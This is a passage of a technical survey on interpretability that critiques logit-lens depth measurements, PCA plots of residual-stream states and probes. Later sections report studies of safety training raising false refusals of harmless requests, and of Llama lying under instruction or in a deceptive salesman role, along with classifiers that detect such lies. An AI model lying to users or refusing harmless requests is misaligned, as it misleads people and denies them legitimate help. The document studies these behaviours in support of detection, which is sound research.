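*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same format, helps to explain why labels matter. It combined the logit lens with activation patching in three models, including Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. In one task, the format is almost the only difficulty. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours, so the model only has to give the right label. The study also used two standard benchmarks, and analysed questions that the models answered correctly.

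In the patching experiment, they ran the same question twice with the options in a different order, so that the correct letter changed, and copied the last position's state from one run into the other. In Olmo, copying the state after layer 24 was enough to switch the output to the other letter. With the lens, the letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the state determined the choice a few layers before the choice was clear in the lens. These layers were largely the same for the colour task and the harder benchmarks, which supports Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that the depth changes little between datasets when the format stays the same.

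When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the lens at first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, in both Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The readout then switched abruptly to the labels in use, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Patching gave the same result in Olmo, where a state from a prompt with the unusual labels clearly promoted the new label only from layer 29 on. With the digits 1 to 4, the readout gave almost no probability to A, B, C and D at any layer.

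Another comparison kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to digits. Layer 29 was again the important one. Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a possible explanation: layer 24 in Olmo encodes the position of the chosen option, and layer 29 encodes the label found there. On this account, Olmo selects an option about five layers before it has the label to output. A lens that scores only the labels will not detect that selection, even if its result is stable across datasets.

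The general type of answer can settle even earlier. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to track predictions across layers on several tasks with fixed answer options, after giving each model four worked examples. The valid options rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the choice among them came in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, a base model with 32 layers, the top-ranked letter on multiple-choice academic questions kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. In sentiment classification, "positive" led on average until the last layer, whatever the final answer.

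A patching experiment supports the division into two stages. The experimenters took the last position's state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer into a run on an academic question. In early layers this made little difference, and the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted the state after a transition in the middle layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The transition matched the layer at which the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top. This is good evidence that the later state carries the type of answer. It doesn't show where the model chooses between "A" and "B", because the experiment measured only which task the output belonged to.

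### Ordinary text

In running text, the model has no short list of options to choose from, and the layer at which its answer settles varies from one token to the next. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of a 12-layer model, "Lincoln" becomes the top prediction after "Abraham" at the first layer. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh layer, and in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the twelfth.

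A token that ranks first at one layer can lose that rank at a later one. Over about 205,000 tokens of text, the tuned lens ranked the true next token first at one or more layers in 47% of cases, but the model's final output did so in only 39%. In about one in six of the cases where the lens ranked the true token first, the final output therefore ranked another token first.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that, on Wikipedia passages, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top readings at the first layer, but about a third of its final predictions. Around 80% of those early readings changed by the final layer, and early readings of rarer tokens changed almost every time. The paper calls this pattern "guess then refine", in which the model starts with guesses based on general word frequencies and corrects them as it takes in the context.

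The correction is clear from the data, but the early guess may be an artifact of the tuned lens. The experimenters tested this by training another lens with updates for the most frequent token reduced by a factor of 1,000. That token still dominated the early readings. This makes a simple training bias in the lens less likely, but it doesn't show that any part of the model uses the early guess.

The same doubt affects the results for different kinds of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the readout at around layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. If the lens shows "the" by default, it will be right from the start whenever the output happens to be "the". The experimenters also recorded the last time that each token rose to the top and found the same pattern, but a default that happens to be right and never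 changes would produce that pattern too.

The depth at which an answer settles depends heavily on which of its tokens is measured, and the first token usually needs the most layers. Experimenters gave models factual prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and kept only the correct answers. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer first became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Later tokens are easier to predict because the text already contains part of the answer, as when "City" follows "New York".

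Aravindan and Kejriwal also briefly tested free text, reading the layers at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th token as Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to maths problems. The next token tended to stabilise near layer 25, the same depth as the multiple-choice letters, though less sharply.

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) reports a larger set of measurements, from six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters run on nine prompts. Hu used the logit lens and counted the eventual token as settled once it led the whole vocabulary and kept that lead. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled 87% of the way through the layers. The readouts usually narrowed to a few candidates in the middle layers,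 well before the eventual token settled.

Llama-3.1-8B was also the only base model in the set, but the text it wrote makes it an unreliable test of whether further training delays settling. Hu had every model choose its top-ranked token at each step and gave it no chat format. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the base model fell into a loop with only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens probably settle early. Repetition is unlikely to explain everything, since gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself often and still settled late. The subject matter also had an effect, with the share of parameters above the average settling layer varying by a factor of up to 1.8 between topics.

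### Recalled facts and worked-out answers

In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) reports that memorised facts become readable extremely late, and calls this "late crystallization". The main test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and base models from five families. For each question, Gao recorded the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer entered the logit lens's top ten. In Mistral-7B, that token did not enter the top ten before the final layer for 27% of the questions. The figure was 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for Pythia-6.9B.

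A serious flaw in Gao's measure is that it groups answers that first appear at the final layer with answers that never appear. These models often get TruthfulQA questions wrong, and Qwen2.5-7B selected the correct answer on only 22% of questions in the multiple-choice version. The readouts can't show when a model settled on an answer it never produces. Many correct answers could also start with any of several words, and the measure tracks only one of them.

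In Gao's control experiment on a sentiment task, only 0.5% of the correct labels counted as late in Qwen and 2% in Mistral, but all of them did in Pythia and Gemma, which could not do the task without examples. Gao excludes Pythia and Gemma from the comparison for that reason. The remaining results seem to show that late readability is specific to facts, but the same objection applies to every TruthfulQA question that a model cannot answer.

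*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also tested Pythia-6.9B, but only on facts that it recalled correctly. One-token answers first reached the top of the readout at about layer 15 of 32. This study used different questions from Gao's, and it used the tuned lens, while Gao mainly used the logit lens. The lens is probably not the main cause of the gap between their results, because Gao got almost the same overall figure for Qwen with a trained lens (85.7% instead of 85.9%). The restriction to correct answers is a more likely explanation for much of the gap.

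Gao also separates computed from memorised knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, answers to questions about logical falsehoods appeared at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while history, psychology and weather all averaged exactly 28.0. Every question in those three categories therefore fell into the group that combines late and missing answers. The result would be the same whether Qwen retrieved each fact at the last layer or had memorised none of them. The difference between the categories may be real, but these figures are weak evidence for its cause. Instruction tuning also mattered, reducing the share of late answers in the same model from 86% to 37%.

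Better evidence on answers the model must work out comes from a task whose difficulty the experimenters can control. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) generated short family stories that end with an unfinished statement of how two people are related. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The longest stories in the main test required ten steps. The answer was always one of 14 single-token words, and the researchers used the logit lens to read it at the last position in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

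In every model, family words as a group became highly probable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. As with the letters, the type of answer became readable before the correct answer did. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct word began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The smaller models mostly showed no difference, but they also answered poorly, so there was little correct reasoning to observe. In almost all the models, the total probability of the family words dipped again in the last few layers.

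Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When they used LoRA on the attention layers alone, family words became readable at about the same depth as before. When they updated all the weights, the words became readable much earlier, especially in the larger models. In these fully trained models, harder stories took more layers than easy ones. Full training also destroyed the models' general ability to write text.

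These results weaken one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's main conclusions, that the hard decision layer is an intrinsic property of the architecture. They based this partly on the layer staying stable under fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned only with LoRA. Although the two studies used different models and tasks, the family stories show that different training can make an answer readable at very different depths in the same architecture. The layer's stability under LoRA may therefore reflect how little LoRA changes the model.

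### How much depends on the lens?

Most of these depths come from the logit lens, which can miss an answer that the unembedding can't yet decode. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and compared them with the logit lens on ordinary text. After the first layer, the tuned lenses ranked the token the model finally predicted first at 28 to 33% of positions, while the logit lens did so at about 1% in the early layers.

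They divide the layers into three phases according to the directions in which the trained lens corrects the state most strongly. These directions become more alike from layer to layer in the first phase, change little in the second and diverge again in the third. On average, the phases cover 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. By the middle phase, the trained lens matched the final token at about 56% of positions and the logit lens at 3 to 10%. The logit lens rose to 30 to 50% in the last phase.

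Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the eventual token is present from the earliest layers, in a form the unembedding cannot decode. This is plausible for the middle layers. The first-layer result has a simpler explanation, because a trained lens can often predict the next token from the current one without the rest of the model, as with "Lincoln" after "Abraham". They acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, so the early matches show that a token is predictable, but not whether the model has settled on it.

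Aravindan and Kejriwal noticed that, as a share of depth, the hard decision layer came earliest in their largest model and latest in their smallest. But they had only four models, each from a different developer. In the eight models Lombardo and colleagues studied, the last phase takes up nearly the same number of layers however deep the model is, so the logit lens becomes useful at a later share of depth in deeper models. The pattern in the four models is therefore not enough to conclude that larger models generally settle earlier.

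The choice of lens can shift the result for a single token by a quarter of the model's layers. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), which introduces a lens called LexFrame, gives an example in which the 32-layer OLMo3-7B is about to produce the word after "The". With readings taken every four layers, LexFrame identifies the token from layer 16 onward, the J-lens from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24. LexFrame carries the state through the model's later layers before reading it, so, like the tuned lens, it can show an answer that the model has not yet computed.

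The choice of lens matters less in small models. In the 12-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens beat the logit lens by at most about 8 percentage points at predicting the true next token, and both lenses showed most of the improvement with depth. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) finds that the logit lens and trained lenses rank attention heads less similarly as models grow. Depths measured with the logit lens in a small model are therefore a poor guide to depths in larger models.

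The settling layer is fairly stable across question sets when the model, lens and labels stay the same. Otherwise, it depends on the token and the kind of answer at least as much as on the model. Qwen3-4B's results on multiple-choice letters support the idea of a sharp decision, but Llama's gradual improvement after layer 18 and the wide spread of depths in ordinary text do not. "Layer 18 of 32" is best understood as the depth at which the logit lens starts to decode Llama's answer letters reasonably well, not the depth at which Llama settles its answers in general.

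## How do PCA plots show responses separating, and what can they hide?

A lens works best on an answer that has its own token. For whole responses, such as refusals, researchers often compare the internal states directly, without converting them to tokens. They usually start with a PCA plot, which reduces each state from several thousand numbers to two, so that it can be drawn as a dot.

### From states to a plot

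The experimenter picks a token position, normally the last, and runs the model on N inputs that end in two different responses, such as refusing and complying. Each run gives one state per layer. At a given layer, PCA subtracts the average state μ from every state h(i), which is called centring, and computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (h(i) − μ)(h(i) − μ)ᵀ

The variance of the states along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the unit vector that maximizes this variance, and the second maximizes it among unit vectors perpendicular to the first. Input i's coordinates on the plot are the inner products of h(i) − μ with these two components.

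PCA does not use the responses, which the experimenter adds afterwards by colouring the points. If the colours form two distinct clouds, the separation cannot come from fitting the method to the responses. This is PCA's main advantage over a trained probe.

Judging by eye when two clouds of points have separated is subjective, so the separation layer needs a rule. A reasonable rule is to train a linear probe at each layer and choose the earliest layer where accuracy on new inputs is at least 90% and remains so in every later layer. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 70% will often give an earlier layer.

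Some researchers instead compare the distance between the classes with the spread inside them:

R = (|μ(A) − μ|² + |μ(B) − μ|²) / (variance within A + variance within B)

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) computed this ratio for nine sets of true and false statements. The ratio peaked at different layers for different sets, so a layer chosen using one kind of statement may work poorly for another.

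### A separation the plot misses

A PCA plot can hide a difference that a classifier finds easily. Suppose, for example, that the state has two entries. The first, x, varies with the wording of the prompt and has a variance of 100. The second, y, is centered on +1 or −1, depending on the response, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each value. Wording and response are unrelated.

The variance of y is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the response and 0.25 from the spread. The first component is therefore x, which accounts for almost 99% of the total variance, but the two responses overlap completely along x. A threshold at y = 0 still gives the right response about 98% of the time, because it fails only when y is more than two standard deviations from the response's mean in the wrong direction. The ratio R doesn't reflect this separation either, since it is only 2/200.5, or about 0.01.

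A plot of two components would show y in this example, because y is the second component. But if wording also changed a third entry, giving it a variance of 25, that entry would become the second component and the plot would no longer show y.

Using the labels can fix this if there is enough data. The experimenter projects every state onto the difference of class means, μ(A) − μ(B), which points from the average state for response B to the average for response A. With unlimited data, this direction is exactly y. With 50 inputs per response, the average x values of the two groups typically differ by about 2 by chance, which is as large as the real difference in y. The estimated direction then lies halfway between x and y, and classifies only about 54% of new inputs correctly.

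Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by accounting for the spread within each class. When the entries vary independently, it divides each entry of the difference by its within-class variance. That turns (2, 2) into about (0.02, 8), which points almost exactly along y again.

Another solution is to pair inputs that have the same wording but lead to different responses. *EasySteer* (2025) presents software for steering models through their internal states, including a version of PCA that first subtracts each pair's midpoint. In the example, this removes x and makes y the first component.

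Using the labels to choose a projection can mislead, because in a space with thousands of dimensions some direction will separate almost any two groups. If 100 states of pure noise, each with 4,096 independent entries, are split at random into two groups of 50, the groups will lie about 13 standard deviations apart along the difference of their means. The gap disappears on new data, so a supervised projection is weak evidence of a real difference unless the plotted points were not used to choose the direction.

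Real models produce cases much like the invented one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes to distinguish true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25 of 32, true and false sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" formed visibly different groups along the probe's direction. That direction accounted for only 1% of the variance, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it accounted for 33%. For simple statements about cities, the probe's direction accounted for 17%, so an ordinary PCA plot would be much more likely to show the difference.

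How much variance a feature accounts for depends partly on how hard it is to compute. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer used both in the same way. But just before that layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The leading components showed clusters only for the easy feature. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, found similar biases in transformers. If the same holds for large models, PCA plots will tend to show simple differences between prompts better than the results of complicated reasoning.

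The directions with the most variance can also have little effect on the output. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that after the third block of GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), keeping only the 32 leading components of GPT-2's final layer preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29 to 269. Pushing the state along the eight leading directions changed the output a fifth as much as pushing it along random ones.

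*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds an angle of 84 to 86 degrees between the direction of the model's prediction and the main axes of variance. Two random directions in a space of that size also meet at nearly 90 degrees, so the angle is not very striking. But the other results on their own make overlap in a PCA plot weak evidence that a model has not yet distinguished two responses.

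### One set of axes per layer, or one for all layers

When PCA is run separately at each layer, each plot has its own axes. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this at four layers of Gemma 3 4B and uses the plots only as illustrations. The first component may reflect the topic at one layer and the response at the next. Its sign is also arbitrary, because the data has the same variance along v and −v, so a cloud that switches sides between two plots may not have moved. EasySteer fixes the sign by flipping the component whenever the positive examples have the lower average projection. Readers can compare how well the clouds separate at different layers, but not the clouds' positions.

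Drawing a trajectory requires shared axes. Pooled PCA gets them by stacking the states from all layers into one dataset. Its covariance matrix is the sum of two parts:

C(pooled) = average over layers of C(l) + average over layers of (μ(l) − μ)(μ(l) − μ)ᵀ

Here μ(l) is the average state at layer l, and μ is the average over all layers. The second part depends only on how the average state changes with depth, regardless of the response. If this part is large, the leading components mostly show which layer a state came from.

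Vector length adds to the problem because states usually grow longer with depth, and variance grows with the square of length. If the states at the last layer are 100 times as long as those at the first and equally spread out relative to their length, they have 10,000 times the variance, and the pooled axes will mostly capture variation in the last few layers. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) avoids this by scaling every state to length one before pooling. Length can also distort a single layer's plot, so *Falsehood and Impossibility* checks whether the first component at layer 12 correlates with length and repeats the PCA on rescaled states.

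Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, use a pooled PCA method they call FlowLens to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. They collect the last position's state at every layer for many prompts, and their plots show smooth curves with the points in order of depth. They report that the average length of a state in Llama-3.2-1B grows from 9 at layer 0 to 942 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so at least one of these details is wrong. They describe centring the data but do not mention rescaling it. Without rescaling, growth on anything like this scale would let the late layers dominate the PCA.

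The description also gives two inconsistent versions of what FlowLens calculates. One stacks the layers as separate rows, so each prompt gets one point per layer. The other joins all of a prompt's states into one long vector, so each prompt gets a single point and no curve. The plotted curves fit the first version.

Liu and colleagues argue that FlowLens is more stable than comparing states by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). They tested 450 questions with and without the final question mark. With the question mark, the average similarity between prompts fell from 1.0 to 0.6 over the layers. Without it, the similarity rose from 0 to 0.6. The FlowLens curves barely changed, with a correlation above 0.98.

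The difference in cosine similarity comes from the prompts' last token. When every prompt ends in a question mark, the last position starts from the same token, so the early states are nearly identical. Without the question mark, each prompt ends in a different word. Cosine similarity correctly reflected this large change in the states, and a method that misses it may show little besides layer depth.

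We also can't learn much about responses from the curves comparing safety prompts with general ones, because they group prompts by dataset, not by whether the model refused. As the share of safety examples in training rose from 0 to 40%, false refusals rose from 63% to 84%, and the third principal component drifted away from its original direction. The change in training data could have caused both without either causing the other.

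Adding a term to the training objective reduced false refusals by about 35 percentage points on one benchmark. Liu and colleagues attribute false refusals to variance concentrated in a few components, but the term, as they write it, rewards that concentration, so its success does not support their explanation.

A smooth curve is not good evidence of structure either. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that a path of purely random steps also looks smooth under PCA. After t of n steps, its coordinate on component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the path traces a parabola in the first two components. A residual stream is also a running sum of updates, though it is not a random walk, so its plots need to be compared with plots of something that has no structure.

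In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the layers as steps in a dynamical system and compare trained weights with random ones. They followed thousands of text fragments through a 24-layer GPT-2 and found that the trajectories formed a tight bundle. When they reset all the weights to random values, the trajectories became straight and nearly parallel. When they reset only the upper 12 layers, the trajectories stopped advancing at layer 12 and drifted around there. The usual path therefore results from training.

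Sarfati and colleagues found that random strings of tokens followed a path similar to that of real text, yet a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. They also found that recovering most of the model's output distribution took about 256 of the 1,024 components, so paths that look similar in a plot can still lead to different outputs.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested whether states return to their usual path after a disturbance. They ran pooled PCA on Llama 3.1 8B, moved the state to various points on the plane of the first two components, and let the model continue. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return, while those moved at layer 0 often ended up far away. Every replacement state had the same average values in all directions outside the plane, which erased most of what was specific to the prompt. The experiment shows that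 the average path is fairly stable, but it can't show whether two responses stay apart.

### A separation that comes from the wording

Two clouds at an early layer can reflect only a difference in wording, so concluding from them that the response is already settled would be the opposite error.

Poulis and colleagues' probe for true statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4. But when they tested it on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one from layers 4 to 10. A probe that detects whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. The probe worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. Someone who tested it only on plain statements would place the separation layer for truth at layer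 4, several layers too early.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar problem with probes for harmful requests. They trained the probes on the last position's final-layer state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the training datasets, but recognised between 0 and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar sets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases in the prompt did nearly as well on the familiar datasets, with most scores above 95%.

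Wang and colleagues then rewrote the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of them as harmful, with an accuracy of only 8 to 37%. Paraphrasing the prompts to change their structure but keep their harmless meaning raised accuracy to between 83 and 100%. The models may still represent harmfulness somewhere in their states, but the probes had an easier difference to learn, the structure of the prompts, and a PCA plot of the same prompts could show that difference too.

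The best control is to keep the wording fixed and vary the response in some other way. If this is impossible, one can fit the classifier on some prompt templates and test it on others. The last token should be controlled in the same way. Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction of their probes, and that ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference to this. A nonsense sentence of the same length as the question also changed the direction, though less, so part of the effect came from the extra text alone.

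To measure how much separation the procedure finds by chance, the experimenter can shuffle the response labels across inputs and repeat every step, including the choice of layer. This check matters most with small test sets and low thresholds. With 40 test inputs, guessing reaches 60% accuracy about 13% of the time at any one layer, and searching 32 layers makes it more likely that at least one will reach 60% by chance.

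Finally, runs should be grouped by what the model did rather than by what the prompt told it to do. If one group contains instructions to lie and the other instructions to be honest, a classifier can succeed by detecting the instruction, even on runs where the model disobeyed. Sorting the runs by output is not enough if most of the lies come from one kind of prompt. A cleaner comparison is between runs with the same instruction but different outputs.

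### Ten clusters within a single layer

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, which tests whether models can report a change to their own internal states. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. In some runs, the experimenters add a vector for an unrelated concept to the model's state at one word's position, in one of the first few layers. The model must then name the affected position or answer "none". The text is the same whichever position they alter, so differences in wording can't separate the ten groups.

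To plot the results, they altered each of ten positions with 100 different concepts and averaged the last position's state over 30 prompts. This gave 1,000 points per layer, and they ran a separate PCA for each layer. In all three models, the ten groups of points, one per altered position, largely overlapped at one layer and formed distinct clusters at the next.

They located this transition with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters without using labels. They matched the clusters to the ten positions on training runs, then measured how often the match held on new runs.

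| Model | Transition layer (counting from 0) | Number of layers | Accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24 | 36 | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 17 | 32 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29 | 48 | 10% |

K-means accuracy rose sharply at these layers. One layer earlier, it was already above chance but far lower.

The transition is unlikely to be an artifact of PCA, because K-means found it separately and it appeared in three model families. When Zou and colleagues ran PCA on the output of each attention head in the transition layer, only one or two heads per model showed clusters for the ten positions. Patching those heads reduced the number of correct reports. The sudden change in the plot probably happens because these heads copy the location to the last position.

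The plots still make the change look cleaner than it is in a single run, because averaging over 30 prompts removes much of the variation due to wording. In the earlier invented example, averaging would reduce the variance of x from 100 to about 3 and leave the response's effect on y unchanged. K-means also depends on distances, so, as in PCA, large differences unrelated to position can hide a small difference due to position. A trained probe might therefore have found the position several layers before the transition, even though k-means accuracy was low there.

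The clusters also show which position the experimenters altered rather than the model's answer. Across label formats, the models named the right position in only 44 to 66% of altered runs. In LLaMA, the clusters had partly mixed again by the last layer.

Zou and colleagues also grouped altered runs by whether the model named any position or answered "none". They took the difference between the two groups' mean states as a direction and tested it on concepts and prompts not used to fit it. The groups began to separate at about layer 17 in Qwen, 13 in LLaMA and 21 in Gemma, four to eight layers before the ten clusters appeared. Whether the model would report a change could therefore be read from its states at earlier layers than those where the position of the change became clear.

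## When do trajectories toward different responses part?

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares the trajectories of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, when it receives the same statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie. The honest and lying trajectories start close together and begin to part at around layer 9. By the later layers, the difference between true and false statements points in nearly opposite directions in the two sets of runs.

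### A direction that turns

At each layer, the experimenters subtract the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. They compute this true-false direction separately for honest and lying runs, then take the cosine similarity of the two directions, c(l), which ranges from 1 when they are the same to −1 when they are opposite.

In the earliest layers, the honest and lying states largely overlap. True and false statements then form separate clusters, arranged in much the same way under both instructions, so c stays near 1. From about layer 9 it falls, passes through zero and approaches −1. To express this as one number, Yang and colleagues define a rotation metric:

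r = the largest value of c(i) − c(j), with layer i in the first half of the stack and layer j in the second

The metric runs from 0 for no turn to 2 for a complete reversal. It is computed on full state vectors, and only the figures use PCA.

They wrote 156 system prompts (instructions that precede the user's message) telling the model to lie, such as "Give answers that oppose what is true." After they removed runs in which the model did not follow the prompt, the metric averaged 1.45. The pattern was noisier for OLMo-3-7B, which followed the prompts less often.

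Yang and colleagues propose that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. But the direction can turn without any such transformation. Suppose the state has one component for whether the statement is true and another, at right angles to it, for the answer the model is about to give. Honest runs answer "True" to true statements, so the two components have the same sign. Successful lies reverse the answer, and with it the sign of the second component:

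d(honest) = a·t + b·o

d(lying) = a·t − b·o

Here t and o are unit vectors for truth and for the coming answer, and a and b are their strengths at a given layer. The cosine is then

c = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If the truth component a stays at 1 while the answer component b grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the cosine c falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8. The rotation metric is then 1.8, even though the model has only added its upcoming answer to the state. The measured rotation could equally reflect this addition or a transformation of the stored fact, so we can't tell from the cosine whether lying overwrites the true answer or leaves it in place.

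### Other tasks and a control

The same experiment on other tasks gave mixed results. To test significance, the experimenters shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave a metric at least as large as the real labels did.

| Task | Average rotation metric | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
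| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination (control) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other, and a plant stands on Alice's left. The control question asks which side the plant is on from Alice's point of view, which the model can read from the prompt. The other question asks about Bob's point of view, so the model has to swap left and right. The left-right direction turned about as far as the true-false direction did when the model lied, so the turn is not specific to deception. The two-component account also predicts this, because Bob's question reverses the answer.

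To induce sycophancy, the system prompt tells the model to agree with the user, who then states a wrong opinion. Yang and colleagues describe the result as the same rotation, but their test doesn't support this, since 63% of the shuffles did at least as well. The direction would also reverse if a late state had merely copied the user's word, because the user's opinion is always wrong and "I believe the statement is True" therefore appears with every false statement.

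The hallucination experiment was meant as a case without a turn. It compared statements that the model judged correctly in at least eight of ten attempts with statements it misjudged in at least eight. True and false statements were harder to separate in the second group, and in late layers the states formed curves rather than two clusters, which makes a single direction less meaningful. The metric was still 0.88, significantly above the shuffled values. The metric is the largest drop among 256 pairs of layers, so random variation alone pushes it up, which may partly explain why it is so far from zero. A value of 1.45 is therefore less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 2, although the lying and spatial results clearly exceed the shuffled values.

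In some runs, the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. If the turn came only from the answer the model was about to give, it should vanish in these runs. The metric fell, but only to 1.03. The instruction may turn the direction somewhat even when the model disobeys it, or the metric may run high on noisy data. The figure comes from only six prompts, which is too few to tell.

### The heads behind the lie

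To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues patched individual attention heads, replacing a head's output in honest runs with its average output in lying runs. They measured how far this moved the margin between "True" and "False", using 20 of the lying prompts with up to 100 statements each. Most heads had little or no effect, and the most influential ones were in layers 13 to 15.

They then patched the most influential heads together, up to 30 at a time. Patching a handful recovered most of the effect on the answer. As that effect grew, the true-false direction in the patched honest runs also turned further from its usual course. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the answer or the direction.

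The authors conclude that the turn and the lie share a common cause, and that the experiment doesn't show that the turn produces the lie. This caution is justified because, in the two-component account, anything that reverses the answer also reverses its component in the state, so the metric would rise automatically. To test whether the turn produces the lie, an experiment would have to prevent the turn while leaving those heads intact, then check whether the model still lies.

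### Failed lies

The cosine describes averages over many runs. To follow single runs, Yang and colleagues projected each state onto three directions:

- True-False, as before.
- Honest-Lie, the difference between the average states of runs that obeyed the honest instruction and runs that obeyed the lying one.
- Success-Fail, the difference between the average states of successful lies and failed ones.

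A failed lie is a run in which the model answers truthfully despite an instruction to lie. Failed lies group with successful lies on the Honest-Lie axis, with honest runs on the Success-Fail axis, and with neither on the True-False axis.

Part of this is true by construction. The Success-Fail direction has to separate successful lies from failed ones, because the experimenters built it from that difference. But they didn't use honest runs to define it, so those runs did not have to fall beside the failed lies. Likewise, they didn't use failed lies to define the Honest-Lie direction, so the failed lies could have fallen anywhere along it. The positions of these left-out groups are good evidence that the model represents the instruction and the outcome separately.

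A detector trained to tell honest runs from lying ones may therefore flag a failed lie, where the user gets a true answer. The Success-Fail axis avoids that problem but has another if the failures are concentrated among certain statements. If the model mostly failed to lie about true statements, for example, the axis would partly separate the answer "True" from the answer "False".

The three kinds of run start close together and separate at around layer 9, where the cosine also starts to fall. Both observations come from the same states, so they don't independently confirm each other. The heads that most affect the answer are four to six layers later, which suggests that the runs separate first by instruction and then by outcome. But the study reports only one onset for all three axes, so it can't confirm that order.

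### Predicting lies from trajectories

Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort runs into honest answers, successful lies and failed lies, using each run's projections onto the three directions across the layers. It was right 90% of the time on new statements, compared with 33% for guessing. It was right 77% of the time on system prompts it had not seen in training.

They then tested lies that no one had asked for. The model plays a role with a motive to deceive, such as a Volkswagen salesman answering a customer's question about the rigged emissions test. It lies in some runs and tells the truth in others, and a third set of runs includes an instruction to be honest. A classifier trained and tested on these runs reached 82%. The classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie reached 68% on the role-playing runs, and the one trained on the role-playing runs reached 76% on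 the runs with explicit instructions.

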